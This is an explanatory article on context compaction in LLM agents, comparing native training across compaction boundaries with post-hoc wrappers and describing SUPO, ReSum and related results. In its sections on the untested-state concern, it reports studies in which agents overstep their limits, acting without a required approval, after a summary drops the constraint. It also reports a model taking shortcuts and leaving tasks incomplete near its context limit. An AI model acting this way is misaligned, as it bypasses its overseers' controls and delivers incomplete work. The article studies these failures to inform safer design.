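# Training language models across context compaction boundaries, compared with adding compaction after training

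## What is compaction, and why might the state after it be untested?

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly calls a large language model, carries out the actions the model requests, such as reading a file or running a command, and adds each result to the text it sends on the next call. The maximum length of that text is the context window, measured in tokens, which are the words and word fragments a model processes. Long tasks outgrow the window, so agents usually rely on compaction, which replaces the earlier history with something much shorter, most often a summary, and lets the agent continue from there. *Slipstream* (2026), a paper on checking such summaries, describes compaction as a routine part of long runs, since agents now trigger it well before the window is full.

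Developers can set up compaction in two ways. With an untrained wrapper, the software around the model replaces the full history with a summary, a switch the model never encountered in training. With native training, the training runs include this switch, as runs in use will. The case for native training rests partly on task scores and partly on a worry about what developers can learn from testing an agent.

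### A coding run with a 200,000-token window

Suppose a coding task produces 500,000 tokens of work on a model with a 200,000-token context window. The harness, the software that runs the model's tools and assembles its input, first loads some fixed material. Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a guide to its coding agent Claude Code, gives representative sizes: 4,200 tokens for the system prompt (the developer's instructions, sent with every call), 1,800 for the project's instruction file, and just under 8,000 in all before the user types anything. The user's request in the guide, to fix a login bug, takes 45 tokens. Each source file the agent then reads adds 1,100 to 2,400 tokens, and test output, edits and the model's explanations add more.

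Harnesses usually compact at a set fraction of the window; Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, give 95% as an example. At 190,000 tokens, then, ordinary work stops and a compactor produces the shortened history. The compactor may be the agent's own model, a different model or a fixed rule. The point of replacement is the compaction boundary, and the input from which the model continues is the post-compaction state. With round, illustrative figures, the two inputs look like this:

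| Part of the input | Just before the boundary | Just after |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, tool list, project instructions | 8,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens, reloaded |
| The user's messages | 500 tokens, word for word | Whatever the summary carries over |
| File contents, command output, test logs | 150,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens of files that the harness reads again |
| The model's reasoning and edits | 31,500 tokens | Whatever the summary carries over |
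| Summary | None | 3,000 tokens |
| Last few turns, word for word | Part of the rows above | 4,000 tokens |
| Total | 190,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens |

About 170,000 tokens later, the run reaches a second boundary, where the compactor compacts the first summary together with the newer turns. These two boundaries divide the whole task into three stretches of work, called segments.

Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, write the post-compaction state as (*I*, *m*, last *k* turns), where *I* is the fixed instructions, *m* is the summary and *k* is the number of recent turns kept word for word (1 in their experiments). Harnesses differ in what they include in *I*. Jiang and colleagues include the user's task, so the original request always stays in context unchanged. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, used the open-source coding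 agent OpenCode, which puts only the system prompt and the summary into the fresh context. A rule in the user's first message is therefore kept only if the summary restates it.

*Context engineering* (He, 2026), a worked guide for Anthropic's developers, logs a run in which an agent compared eight review documents of about 41,000 tokens each. After the first four, the input stood at 169,164 tokens. The next four pushed it past the compaction trigger, the model wrote a summary of 2,783 tokens, and the next logged input held 5,635. Of six details checked afterwards, the summary contained all three central facts, such as the lifespan of a laboratory worm, but none of the three figures from appendix tables. It also recorded that the agent had read the second batch of documents but had not yet written its note on them, so the agent next had to write about roughly 165,000 tokens of text that was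 no longer in its input.

The harness normally stores the full transcript and could in principle write a fresh summary from it before every call. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that summarizing a history of 800,000 tokens into 100,000 would cost about $13 and take about 26 minutes for a single query. Agents therefore carry the compacted version forward, and whatever it omits stays out of the model's input unless the agent retrieves it. Larger context windows delay compaction but don't eliminate it, and Anthropic notes that it works the same way on its models with million-token windows. Agents may also have reason to compact before the window is full, because models recall less accurately from long inputs, an effect known as context rot.

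### Three ways to shorten a history

A summary rewrites the user's messages, the model's reasoning, the tool results and any earlier summary together. Tirmazi and colleagues distinguish selection, which keeps a subset of the original items, from generation, which can produce text that appeared nowhere in the original. Selection can only leave things out, but a generated summary can also be wrong. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that nobody can detect such errors from the compacted context alone.

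Context editing deletes or masks chosen parts of the history and leaves the rest unchanged. It usually clears old tool results. For example, a placeholder replaces a file's contents, but the record that the agent read the file remains. Clearing needs no model call, the agent can read the file again, and the user's messages stay word for word, so any rules in them are kept. In He's run with clearing, one pass freed about 164,000 tokens. Edited histories can have their own oddities, though. In each of the first two turns after clearing began, the agent called its note-taking tool with an empty note, and it wrote a proper one only on the third attempt. A single run isn't enough to tell whether clearing caused this.

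A memory tool lets the model write notes to files outside the context window and read them back later. It doesn't remove anything from the window, so developers combine it with one of the other methods or with a fresh session. In one test, an agent read four of eight documents and saved a note of about 3,000 tokens. A second session with access to the note opened only the remaining four, and its input peaked at 173,000 tokens. A session without the note read all eight and peaked at 334,000. The notes preserve only what the model wrote down at the time, so they are as fallible as a summary.

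### How training depends on the states it visits

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and scoring the attempts. The policy is the model seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to possible next outputs, given the current input. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from first prompt to final score, and the reward is that score. Jiang and colleagues' baseline uses the simplest kind: 1 if the agent solves the task and 0 if it does not. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to increase

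J(θ) = E[R(τ)],

the average reward R over rollouts τ that the policy itself produces. In the method they build on, the model makes several attempts at each task, eight in their case. The algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average of its group, then makes the outputs of the better attempts more probable and those of the worse ones less so.

Training directly rewards or penalises outputs only in states that some rollout visited. If every rollout ends before the context window fills, none reaches a post-compaction state, so the reward never bears directly on what the model does there. The model uses the same parameters for every input, so habits learned in one kind of state carry over to others, often well, but training has not checked whether they work after compaction. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes a similar problem with input length, and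 partly attributes models' lower precision on long inputs to training data that contains more short sequences than long ones.

### The untested-state concern

Testing has the same limitation as training. Suppose developers train and test a model on unbroken histories, drawn from an input distribution D. In a long deployment, the model works from post-compaction states, drawn from a different distribution D′. If the test finds a rule violation in 1% of runs, that figure estimates the violation rate under D, and adding more runs would not make it a direct estimate of the rate under D′.

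Applying the earlier test result after compaction requires assuming that the model acts on the summary as it would have acted on the full history. Jiang and colleagues measure how closely this holds. They let the model continue from the compacted history, then compute, for each token, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its probabilities and those the same model assigns with the full history in view. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. A value near zero would be good reason to trust the earlier test result at that point in the run, but it would not show that the model behaves well, because its behavior with the full history may also be flawed. *Governance Decay* (2026) cites work by Gamage in which models follow rules about what not to do less reliably as a conversation grows, even without compaction. Gamage attributes this to diluted attention, whereas compaction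 can delete the rule entirely.

A post-compaction state looks like a short prompt with a handover note, which models often encounter. It is unusual because the agent is also deep into a half-finished task, its files have already changed, and its only record of why may be a second-hand account that contains mistakes. That could go wrong in two quite different ways, and we can infer little about one from evidence about the other.

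The first is reduced competence, where the agent fails at a task it could otherwise have finished. Results vary by model. Salle and colleagues moved the compaction trigger between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens and found no measurable effect on task scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The older GPT-5.3-Codex's score on PaperBench, a test of reproducing research papers, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 at the lowest trigger. They ran each task twice and used three papers, so they could have missed small effects. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents, found that compaction hardly changed the runs of its more thorough agents, but the share of long, repetitive runs rose from 11% to 23% among those prone to stopping early. The kind of task matters too. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) notes that a coding agent still has its progress in the repository after the history is gone,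 whereas the evidence a search agent has gathered is mostly in the context.

The second is changed conduct, where the agent may finish the task but break a rule on the way or act on authority it does not have. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes an agent that must restore a failed production service. The compacted context keeps the goal and the fact that an earlier version is available, but it omits the requirement to wait for the release owner's approval, and the agent goes ahead without waiting. In the paper's experiments, agents overstepped their limits in 0% of runs when the compacted context kept the constraints and in 87% when it omitted them.

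Those two figures suggest that a model's conduct may depend less on how new the state is than on what it contains. Whatever its training, a model cannot follow a rule that is missing from its input unless it looks for the rule. Rules are easily lost because instructions take up so little room. In He's run without compaction, the user's prompt made up 0.1% of the final input. Salle and colleagues found that the first summary dropped, on average, about one of three anti-cheating rules in a programming task. The agent could recover its progress from disk but not the rules, which existed nowhere else, so the loss did not show in the task scores. A developer who looks only at success rates would conclude that compaction is harmless for these models.

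### Two positions on training across the boundary

One view is that training across compaction boundaries removes this concern, because an agent that has crossed a boundary thousands of times in training should be no more likely to fail there than at any other step. The states after compaction become ordinary training states, and the reward depends on both the summaries the model writes and what it does with them. Testers can also run their tests across boundaries. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, train this way and report better coding results than the same base model achieves with compaction added at inference time. They also say the method was used to train GLM-5.2, a large open model.

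On the other view, native training only changes which states go untested. Salle and colleagues do not argue this, but their results give it some support. Training rollouts contain only the compactions that the training set-up produces. Jiang and colleagues trained with a 32,000-token limit, one fixed summary prompt and at most three compactions per rollout. The GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run at the lowest trigger that Salle and colleagues tried. This compares a small research model with commercial ones, so it proves nothing about any released product, but it shows how much compaction in use can differ from compaction in training. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, developers can also choose when to compact, replace the default summary prompt, keep or drop recent turns, and substitute their own summariser, and each choice yields a somewhat different D′.

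A defender of native training can argue that no training matches deployment exactly, and that a model trained on many summaries should cope with unfamiliar ones. This is plausible for competence, which the reward measures, but less obviously true for conduct. If the reward is 1 for a solved task and 0 otherwise, a rollout still gets 1 when the summary drops the user's rule and the agent then solves the task by breaking it.

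## How does compaction work when it is added after training?

Compaction can be added after training with code that only has to count tokens, request a summary and change what the next model call receives. Developers can therefore build it around any model that accepts text. Anthropic's developer platform is a good example because its documentation covers each of these steps, though not how Anthropic trained the models that use compaction.

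Anthropic describes three ways to compact a conversation. Its servers can summarize the conversation automatically once the input reaches a token threshold, the developer's program can ask them for a summary on demand, or developers can write their own summarizer instead. Anthropic now recommends the on-demand version wherever it is available, although both server versions are still in beta. The threshold version is easier to follow, and AWS's *Compaction*, a guide for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud, documents it in full.

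### One compaction, step by step

Anthropic's API counts the input tokens and starts a compaction when they exceed a trigger, which is 150,000 tokens by default and can be set no lower than 50,000. Other harnesses set the trigger as a share of the context window. Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* gives a default of 90%, as does *Compaction*, the UK AI Security Institute's guide to the settings in Inspect, its software for testing models. On a model with a million-token window, Anthropic's default would start compaction at 150,000 tokens and the other two at 900,000, so the same model can do very different amounts of work before its first compaction.

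The token count that triggers compaction can be wrong. Anthropic's software development kit (SDK) has a separate compaction feature, and Anthropic's *Context editing* gives an example in which the SDK counts 334,400 tokens after a web search when the real context might be only 63,000. The SDK compacts far too early because its count includes text that the search tool reread from a cache over several internal calls.

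Once the input passes the trigger threshold, the model receives the conversation along with a summarization prompt. Anthropic's default prompt for threshold compaction is five sentences. In it, Anthropic tells the model that the summary will replace the raw history and asks for "anything that would be helpful, including the state, next steps, learnings etc.", but doesn't mention the user's rules. The SDK's longer prompt has five headings and covers constraints the user specified, the user's preferences and any promises made to the user. With either prompt, the model still decides which details fit these descriptions.

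Developers can write their own prompt, which replaces the default completely. One example in AWS's guide reads "Focus on preserving code snippets, variable names, and technical decisions." A developer who copied it would remove the default's request for next steps. In the on-demand version, a classifier screens custom prompts first, and if it flags one, the API returns no summary.

The summary replaces the conversation but not the system prompt, which stays word for word. By default, the API drops every message before the summary, including the user's first. To keep more, a developer can have the API pause after the summary, then add recent messages or a reminder of the rules before the run continues. On-demand compaction can instead leave the last few turns unsummarized. On some Claude models, these turns can also keep their "thinking", the reasoning a model writes before it answers. On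 those models, turns that a developer adds back after threshold compaction lose their thinking, so the model can see what it did but not the reasoning behind it.

The API returns the summary in a labeled block at the start of the model's response. The harness includes that block in later requests, and the API drops everything before it. In AWS's example, the summarizing call takes in 180,000 tokens and produces 3,500. The model then continues with an input of 23,000 tokens.

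Other harnesses insert the summary elsewhere. In the SDK's example, it becomes the only message left, presented as the model's own earlier words. The *Claude Code* guide for LiteLLM, which passes requests to many companies' models, describes adding the summary at the front as system text, where a developer's instructions normally go. The difference could affect how much weight the model gives the summary. On-demand summaries carry a signature, and the API rejects altered ones, so a developer can read a summary but has to correct any mistake in a separate message or request a new summary.

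After threshold compaction, the model continues in the same response. If the SDK compacts while a tool call is still waiting for its result, it deletes the call before summarizing, and the model must make the call again if it still needs the result. On-demand compaction can run in the background, so the agent keeps working and the harness swaps in the summary when it arrives.

Model support differs between the threshold and on-demand versions of compaction. Anthropic's earlier documentation page, *Compaction*, listed Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 for threshold compaction. AWS lists only Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 for threshold compaction on its own service, and gives Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as examples of models that support on-demand compaction. Anthropic's current overview doesn't list supported models, which are covered on the separate pages for each version.

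### Clearing tool results and taking notes

Anthropic's other two features, context editing and the memory tool, leave more of the conversation intact. Their defaults compare with those for compaction as follows:

| Feature | Default trigger | What leaves the input | What stays word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold compaction | 150,000 tokens | All messages before the summary | System prompt |
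| On-demand compaction | None; the developer's program requests it | The messages that the summary covers | System prompt and any turns the developer keeps |
| SDK compaction | 100,000 tokens | All messages | System prompt |
| Clearing of tool results | 100,000 tokens | All tool results except those of the last three tool uses | The user's messages, the model's text and the record of each tool call |
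| Memory tool | None; the model chooses when to write | Nothing | Everything |

Context editing runs on Anthropic's servers before the prompt reaches the model, so the developer's copy of the conversation stays complete. It is available on all supported Claude models. The API clears the oldest tool results first, and developers can exempt particular tools or set a minimum amount to clear each time. The minimum exists because the API can reuse its earlier processing of a prompt, and clearing text forces it to redo some of that work.

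The memory tool gives the model six file commands: view, create, replace text, insert, delete and rename. The developer hosts the files. When a developer combines the tool with context editing, the model receives an automatic warning as the input nears the length at which old tool results are cleared, so it can save what it needs first. Inspect gives a similar warning before compaction when a memory tool is available. Even with a warning, the model has to guess what it will need later.

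Anthropic launched context editing and the memory tool with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Its launch post, *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, reports that context editing alone improved performance by 29% over the baseline on an internal set of complex search tasks, and that using it with the memory tool improved performance by 39%. In a separate 100-turn web-search evaluation, context editing cut token use by 84%. Some later accounts, including Crosley's *Context Compaction Is Becoming a Training Objective*, attribute the 84% to the two features together, but Anthropic's post attributes it to context editing.

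These figures are Anthropic's own, for its own product, and the post gives no baseline scores, task counts or margins of error. The 100-turn evaluation also used a weak alternative, since Anthropic notes that workflows without editing would have run out of context and failed. The figures suggest that clearing old results is better than leaving the history alone, but they include no comparison between clearing and summaries.

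### Masking compared with summaries

Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *The Complexity Trap*. They ran SWE-agent, an open-source coding harness, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from GitHub. They tested each model with its full history, with masking and with summaries. Masking replaced tool outputs more than ten turns old with a short placeholder and kept all of the model's reasoning and actions. In the summary runs, a model condensed 21 turns at a time and left the latest ten untouched. Runs could last up to 250 turns. The table gives the share of issues solved and the average cost per issue.

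| Model | Full history | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

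Masking cost less than summaries in four of the five configurations. The two methods' solve rates were also within one point of each other in four of the five, well inside the margins of error of three to four points. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking, where masking's solve rate was five points higher. Both methods performed clearly worse there than the full history, and Lindenbauer and colleagues mark both drops as statistically significant. Their general conclusion that neither method significantly reduces performance does not account for this case.

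Masking does well partly because tool outputs take up most of a coding agent's context, about 84% of the tokens in an average turn in the team's preliminary tests. It also avoids the cost of writing summaries, which was as much as 7.2% of the total cost in the summary runs. Summaries also lengthened some runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking averaged 52 turns with summaries, 44 with masking and 50 with its full history. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that a summary can obscure signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop, which would fit the rise in long, repetitive runs that *Same Context, Different Agents* found among some agents. But masking can lengthen runs too, as it did by 13% for Qwen3-32B without thinking.

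Masking only slows the growth of the context, since the model's reasoning and actions still pile up, so a long enough run eventually needs a summary as well. The team therefore tried masking first and summarizing only after many more turns. On 50 issues, this cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summaries alone. It required tuning, because costs went up when the team combined the settings of the two separate methods. Settings also didn't carry over between harnesses. In OpenHands, another coding harness, keeping ten turns of tool output sharply reduced performance, and masking matched summaries again only after the team tuned that number.

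The experiment is limited evidence about current agents. Its models date from 2025, and newer ones may make better use of a long history or a summary. Crosley also notes that OpenAI stepped back from SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 over flawed tests and contamination, though this affects the absolute scores more than a comparison between methods on the same model. The most important limit here is that the system prompt and the user's task stayed in context under both methods, so the experiment could not show what happens when a summary omits part of the user's request.

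### The case for a wrapper

A wrapper works with almost any model, including one whose weights the developer cannot change. LiteLLM accepts the same compaction setting for any model it passes requests to, and can have a different model write the summary. Inspect can use the model provider's own compaction if it exists, and an ordinary summary otherwise. UK AISI calls the provider's version "native compaction", which refers to who performs the compaction, not to native training.

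Developers can also change a wrapper's trigger or prompt without retraining the model, whereas changing a trained habit takes another training run. If an agent makes mistakes after a compaction boundary, they can read the prompt and usually the summary to find out why. Some providers, however, return the compacted history in their own format, which people may be unable to read.

Finally, a developer can store important rules outside the summary, either in the system prompt, in a file that the harness reloads, or in a message added during the pause after compaction. This works for rules the developer knows in advance. But if a user says halfway through a session not to delete anything until they confirm, that rule is part of the conversation, and the harness would have to identify it as a rule before it could store it separately.

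### What the model has not learned

The main argument against a wrapper is that the model hasn't been trained to judge what a summary leaves out or how far to trust it. If a summary lists two failed fixes for a bug, the model cannot tell whether those were the only two it tried. If the summary says all tests pass, the model may not know whether that was before or after its last edit. It may trust the summary too much and build on outdated claims, or trust it too little and fill its new context window by rereading files. Training across the compaction boundary could penalize either habit when it led to a failed task. With a wrapper, the developer can only add an instruction, such as one to rerun the tests after compaction, and see whether it helps.

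Salle and colleagues' results for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 suggest that this may matter less for strong models. But unless we know how the companies trained the two models, we cannot tell whether those results reflect general ability or practice with compaction. Anthropic advises against SDK compaction for tasks that need precise recall of early details or the exact state of many variables.

A model without such training may also write poor notes. In *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, reports that Sonnet 4.5 often wrote notes to files without being asked. Cognition tried relying on these notes in place of its own summarizing system, and performance fell. The notes sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details, and Cognition wrote that "the model didn't know what it didn't know". Cognition thought better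 prompting would probably improve the notes.

### Rushing to finish near the limit

Problems can also start before the boundary. Anthropic had built Sonnet 4.5 to track how many tokens it had left, and Cognition found that the model took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it seemed to expect the window to run out, even with plenty of room left. Cognition called this "context anxiety". The model consistently underestimated its remaining tokens, though it gave precise figures. Reminders at the start of the prompt were not enough, so Cognition repeated them at the end. Cognition also turned on the million-token window but capped use at 200,000 tokens, after which the model behaved normally. Cognition gives no failure rates, but Anthropic reports the same behavior from its own work.

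Compaction should have made the rush unnecessary, because the harness would have shortened the history and let the work continue. In Anthropic's tests, however, compaction alone was not enough for Sonnet 4.5 to perform well on long tasks. Anthropic's engineers turned to context resets, in which the harness clears the context window and starts a fresh agent with a structured handover note. When they later used the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the model did not rush, and the resets had become what Anthropic calls "dead weight". The engineers could remove the resets without retraining the model, but they had to test it first to learn that it didn't need them.

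## How is a model trained across a compaction boundary?

In an agent that compacts its history, developers can train both the model that does the task and the compactor. The table groups the main methods by which of these each training stage changes.

| | Compactor left as it is | Compactor trained |
|---|---|---|
| Agent not trained on compacted histories | Untrained wrapper | ReSum, first stage (a separate summarizer) |
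| Agent trained on compacted histories | ReSum, second stage (the agent) | SUPO, MemAgent, MEM1, Context-Folding, AgentFold |

ReSum appears twice because it first trains a separate summarizer and then trains the agent to work from that summarizer's summaries. For the methods in the last cell, the same model does the task and shortens the history, so one training run can improve both abilities.

These methods all date from 2025. The experiments with SUPO, ReSum, MemAgent and MEM1 used open models of 3 to 36 billion parameters, so their scores are a poor guide to how well current agents perform. The methods matter because later work builds on them. Li and colleagues cite several in their paper on CompactionRL, and *ContextPilot* (2026) uses ReSum and SUPO as baselines.

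### The common algorithm

Most of these methods adapt Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the group-comparison method described earlier. With compaction included, one round of training goes like this:

1. The model starts several attempts at the same task, often eight. Each runs normally until its input reaches the trigger length.
2. The harness asks for a summary, and the model or a separate summarizer writes one.
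3. The harness clears the input and restarts the model from the original task prompt and the summary. If the input reaches the trigger again, steps 2 and 3 repeat.
4. The attempt ends when the model gives a final answer or hits a limit on steps or summaries.
5. A program or a second model checks the answer and gives the whole attempt one reward, usually 1 or 0.
6. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage, and every segment of the attempt receives the same one.
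7. The algorithm updates the model. Tokens that the model wrote become more probable if their advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

Apart from the restarts and the shared advantage, this is ordinary GRPO. The training software processes each segment as a short run whose prompt includes a summary, so developers can keep most of their existing software.

### A rollout with three segments

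Suppose a research agent has to name the author of an obscure article. Its window holds 32,000 tokens, and it compacts at 29,000. With round, illustrative figures, one attempt might look like this:

| Tokens | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 | Does the update apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task prompt | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | No |
| Summary from the previous segment | None | 800 | 800 | No |
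| The model's reasoning, tool calls and answer | 6,000 | 5,200 | 3,000 | Yes |
| Search results and web pages | 22,000 | 22,000 | 9,000 | No |
| Instruction to summarize | 200 | 200 | None | No |
| New summary | 800 | 800 | None | Yes |
| Total | 30,000 | 30,000 | 13,800 | |

The three segments total 73,800 tokens. The update applies to the 15,800 that the model wrote, and the rest are input. A summary counts as output in the segment where the model writes it and as input in the next one.

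Now suppose the agent opens the right article in segment 1, but its first summary leaves the article out. The agent spends the other two segments searching elsewhere, gives the wrong name and gets a reward of 0. If three of the eight attempts in the group succeed, the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. This attempt's advantage is (0 − 0.375) / 0.484, or about −0.77. The update makes all 15,800 tokens less probable, including those in the searches that found the article.

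The algorithm never compares the summary with the history it replaced, so a bad summary lowers the reward only if it leads to a wrong answer later. If the agent had happened to find the article again in segment 3 and answered correctly, four of the eight attempts would have succeeded, and the same faulty summary would have received an advantage of +1.

Training can still improve summaries. Attempts whose summaries keep the important evidence should succeed more often, so over many tasks the updates favor these summaries. But a single attempt is only a weak signal of summary quality, because the reward also depends on everything else that happened in the attempt. If all eight attempts fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

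### SUPO: training the agent and its summaries together

*Scaling LLM Multi-turn RL with End-to-end Summarization-based Context Management* (Lu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) treats writing a summary as one more action the model can take. Its algorithm is called summarization-augmented policy optimization (SUPO). The harness triggers a summary when the input reaches 95% of the context window, so the model learns what to write but doesn't choose when.

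Before asking for the summary, the harness drops the latest action and its result, because a single long search result could otherwise overflow the window. A search agent can repeat the search, but dropping the action could matter outside these experiments. If the dropped action edited a file, the file stays changed and the summary has no record of the edit.

The mathematical basis for SUPO is a proof that the learning signal for a long rollout is the sum of the signals for its segments. The probability of a whole rollout is a product of the model's probabilities for its own outputs and the environment's probabilities for the tool results. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because they don't depend on the model's parameters θ. One term remains for each output, and the terms can be grouped by segment:

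∇J(θ) = E[ R · Σᵢ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | s, mᵢ₋₁, turns so far in segment i) ]

Here R is the final reward, s is the task prompt, mᵢ₋₁ is the summary from the previous segment, and the aₜ are the outputs in segment i, including the summary at its end. The model's probability for each output depends only on the text in its input at the time. No training example has to contain the whole history, so a rollout can be much longer than the context window.

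The advantage of rollout j in a group of G rollouts, with G set to 8, is

Aⱼ = (Rⱼ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G),

and every token the model wrote in any segment of that rollout gets the same Aⱼ. SUPO then maximizes

J(θ) = E[ (1/Z) Σⱼ Mⱼ Σₖ min(ρₖAⱼ, clip(ρₖ, 0.80, 1.28)Aⱼ) ].

The inner sum runs over the tokens k that the model wrote in rollout j, and Z is the number of such tokens in the whole group. The ratio ρₖ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that produced the rollout. Clipping this ratio limits how much one update can change the model. Mⱼ is 1 if the rollout produced a final answer within the limits on steps and summaries, and 0 if it did not.

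Lu and colleagues tested two of these choices by changing them. The first was to average rewards over rollouts rather than over segments. Suppose two of eight rollouts succeed with three segments each, and six fail with one segment each. The average reward is 0.25 over rollouts but 0.5 over segments, because each success counts three times. Averaging over segments lowers the advantage of a success from 1.73 to 1.00. It also gave worse results, and Lu and colleagues think this is because it weakens the signal from long successful rollouts.

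The second choice was the mask Mⱼ, which removes unfinished rollouts from the update. Without it, the algorithm penalized long rollouts that reached the limit before finishing, even when their summaries were good. The model shifted toward finishing within a single segment, and the success rate of rollouts that included a summary fell to zero during training. However, the mask also prevents the algorithm from penalizing a poor summary that makes the agent repeat itself until it reaches the limit.

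The original paper covers two tasks. In CodeGym, the agent must solve programming problems through a long series of function calls, without writing code. Lu and colleagues trained on 12,800 problems and tested on 128 others that needed more calls on average. BrowseComp-Plus consists of hard research questions about a fixed collection of documents, and the team trained on 730 questions and tested on 100. They published the work in July 2026 as *Beyond the Context Window*, and its conference poster adds results for SWE-bench Verified, the set of software issues described earlier. GRPO runs stopped at the end of one window, whereas SUPO runs could continue through several.

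| Task and method | Window × maximum segments | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after | Average tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGym, GRPO | 32K × 1 | 32.0% | 44.5% | 52.1 |
| CodeGym, SUPO | 4K × 8 | 32.8% | 47.7% | 54.7 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, GRPO | 64K × 1 | 28.0% | 39.0% | 6.7 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, SUPO | 64K × 3 | 31.0% | 53.0% | 19.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified, GRPO | 32K × 1 | 43.6% | 48.0% | 27.8 |
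| SWE-bench Verified, SUPO | 32K × 10 | 46.8% | 55.0% | 74.9 |

CodeGym is the fairest comparison because both methods had the same total budget of 32,000 tokens. SUPO's lead there is 3.2 points, or four problems out of 128, which could easily be due to chance. Even so, the model did as well with eight windows of 4,000 tokens as with one of 32,000.

The gains on the other two tasks are larger, but SUPO also had three times GRPO's total budget on one and ten times on the other, and it made almost three times as many tool calls. Some of the improvement must come from being able to keep working for longer. However, the poster reports that SUPO also beats GRPO when both have the same total budget. The SUPO rows include compaction from the start, so their scores before training show the effect of the wrapper alone, which added about three points on BrowseComp-Plus and on SWE-bench Verified.

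Lu and colleagues show sample summaries from before and after training. In one CodeGym problem, the agent must compare every pair of students in a class of 13 and count the pairs in which the later student is taller. Before training, its summary included the count so far but not which pairs it had compared. After training, the summary included the count, 41, along with the last pair compared and the next pair to try. On a research question, the agent found the key article both before and after training, but only the trained agent's summary kept the article and its authors' names, one of which was the answer.

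The first of these two selected examples contains a small error. The summary gives (4, 6) as the last pair compared, but working through the heights shows that the count reaches 41 at (5, 6), which fits the summary's instruction to continue from (5, 7). The error would not affect an agent that followed this instruction. If the agent then answered correctly, the reward would reinforce the whole summary, including the error.

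Lu and colleagues used SUPO to train a model on BrowseComp-Plus with at most two summaries per attempt. When they allowed up to 23 at test time, its accuracy rose from 53% to 60%, the highest of the models they tested this way, including the base model and the GRPO-trained model, both with compaction added. This is good evidence that the skill can carry over to longer chains of summaries than those used in training, although the task, context window and summary prompt stayed the same.

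### ReSum: training the agent but not the summarizer

ReSum gives the two jobs to different models. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReSum*, start with existing web-search agents that have 32,000-token windows. When an agent nears its limit, a separate model summarizes the history, and the agent continues from the question and the summary. Wu and colleagues note that the agents never encountered this kind of input in training and may at first reason poorly from it, which is the worry about untrained wrappers in a mild form. (*ReSum* (2026) is a different method with the same name, for models that write summaries while reasoning through a problem.)

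In the first stage, Wu and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B to write summaries for a search agent, then fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model as a summarizer on more than 9,000 of the resulting pairs of histories and summaries. In the second stage, they trained the agents with ReSum-GRPO on 1,000 questions. The reward was 1 if a language model judged that the final answer matched the correct one, and 0 if it didn't match or the attempt broke the required output format. Every segment of a rollout received the same advantage, as in SUPO.

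ReSum differs from SUPO in which tokens the update covers. In the earlier example, ReSum would treat the two summaries as input and train only on the agent's 14,200 tokens of reasoning, tool calls and answers. The agent can learn to work from summaries and to gather material that summarizes well, but the summarizer doesn't change, even when its omissions cause a failure. ReSum is simpler for developers who already have a summarizer they trust, or who want to use one summarizer with several agents.

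Wu and colleagues tested agents of three sizes on three sets of questions that require long searches: GAIA, BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-zh. The table shows the average of the three scores. Each score is the share of questions an agent answered correctly in a single attempt.

| Agent | No compaction, no further training | Compaction added, no further training | Compaction added after ordinary GRPO | ReSum-GRPO |
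|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebSailor-3B | 12.4% | 18.6% | 21.4% | 22.5% |
| WebSailor-7B | 16.9% | 22.2% | 23.7% | 27.3% |
| WebSailor-30B | 27.2% | 29.1% | 30.9% | 33.4% |

Comparing the last two columns isolates the effect of training across the boundary. Both groups of agents had reinforcement learning and used compaction in the test, but only the ReSum-GRPO agents had trained with summaries. They scored 2.4 points higher on average, though on GAIA the largest agent only matched its counterpart and the smallest scored slightly lower. Adding compaction to agents with no further training raised scores more, by 4.5 points.

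The paper's abstract reports a further gain of 8.2% from ReSum-GRPO, but the scores in its tables average 4.4 points above those of the same agents with compaction and no further training. Wu and colleagues also say that ordinary GRPO fails to teach agents to reason from summaries. Yet with compaction, agents trained with ordinary GRPO scored about two points higher than agents with no further training, so some of what they learned on unbroken histories carried over.

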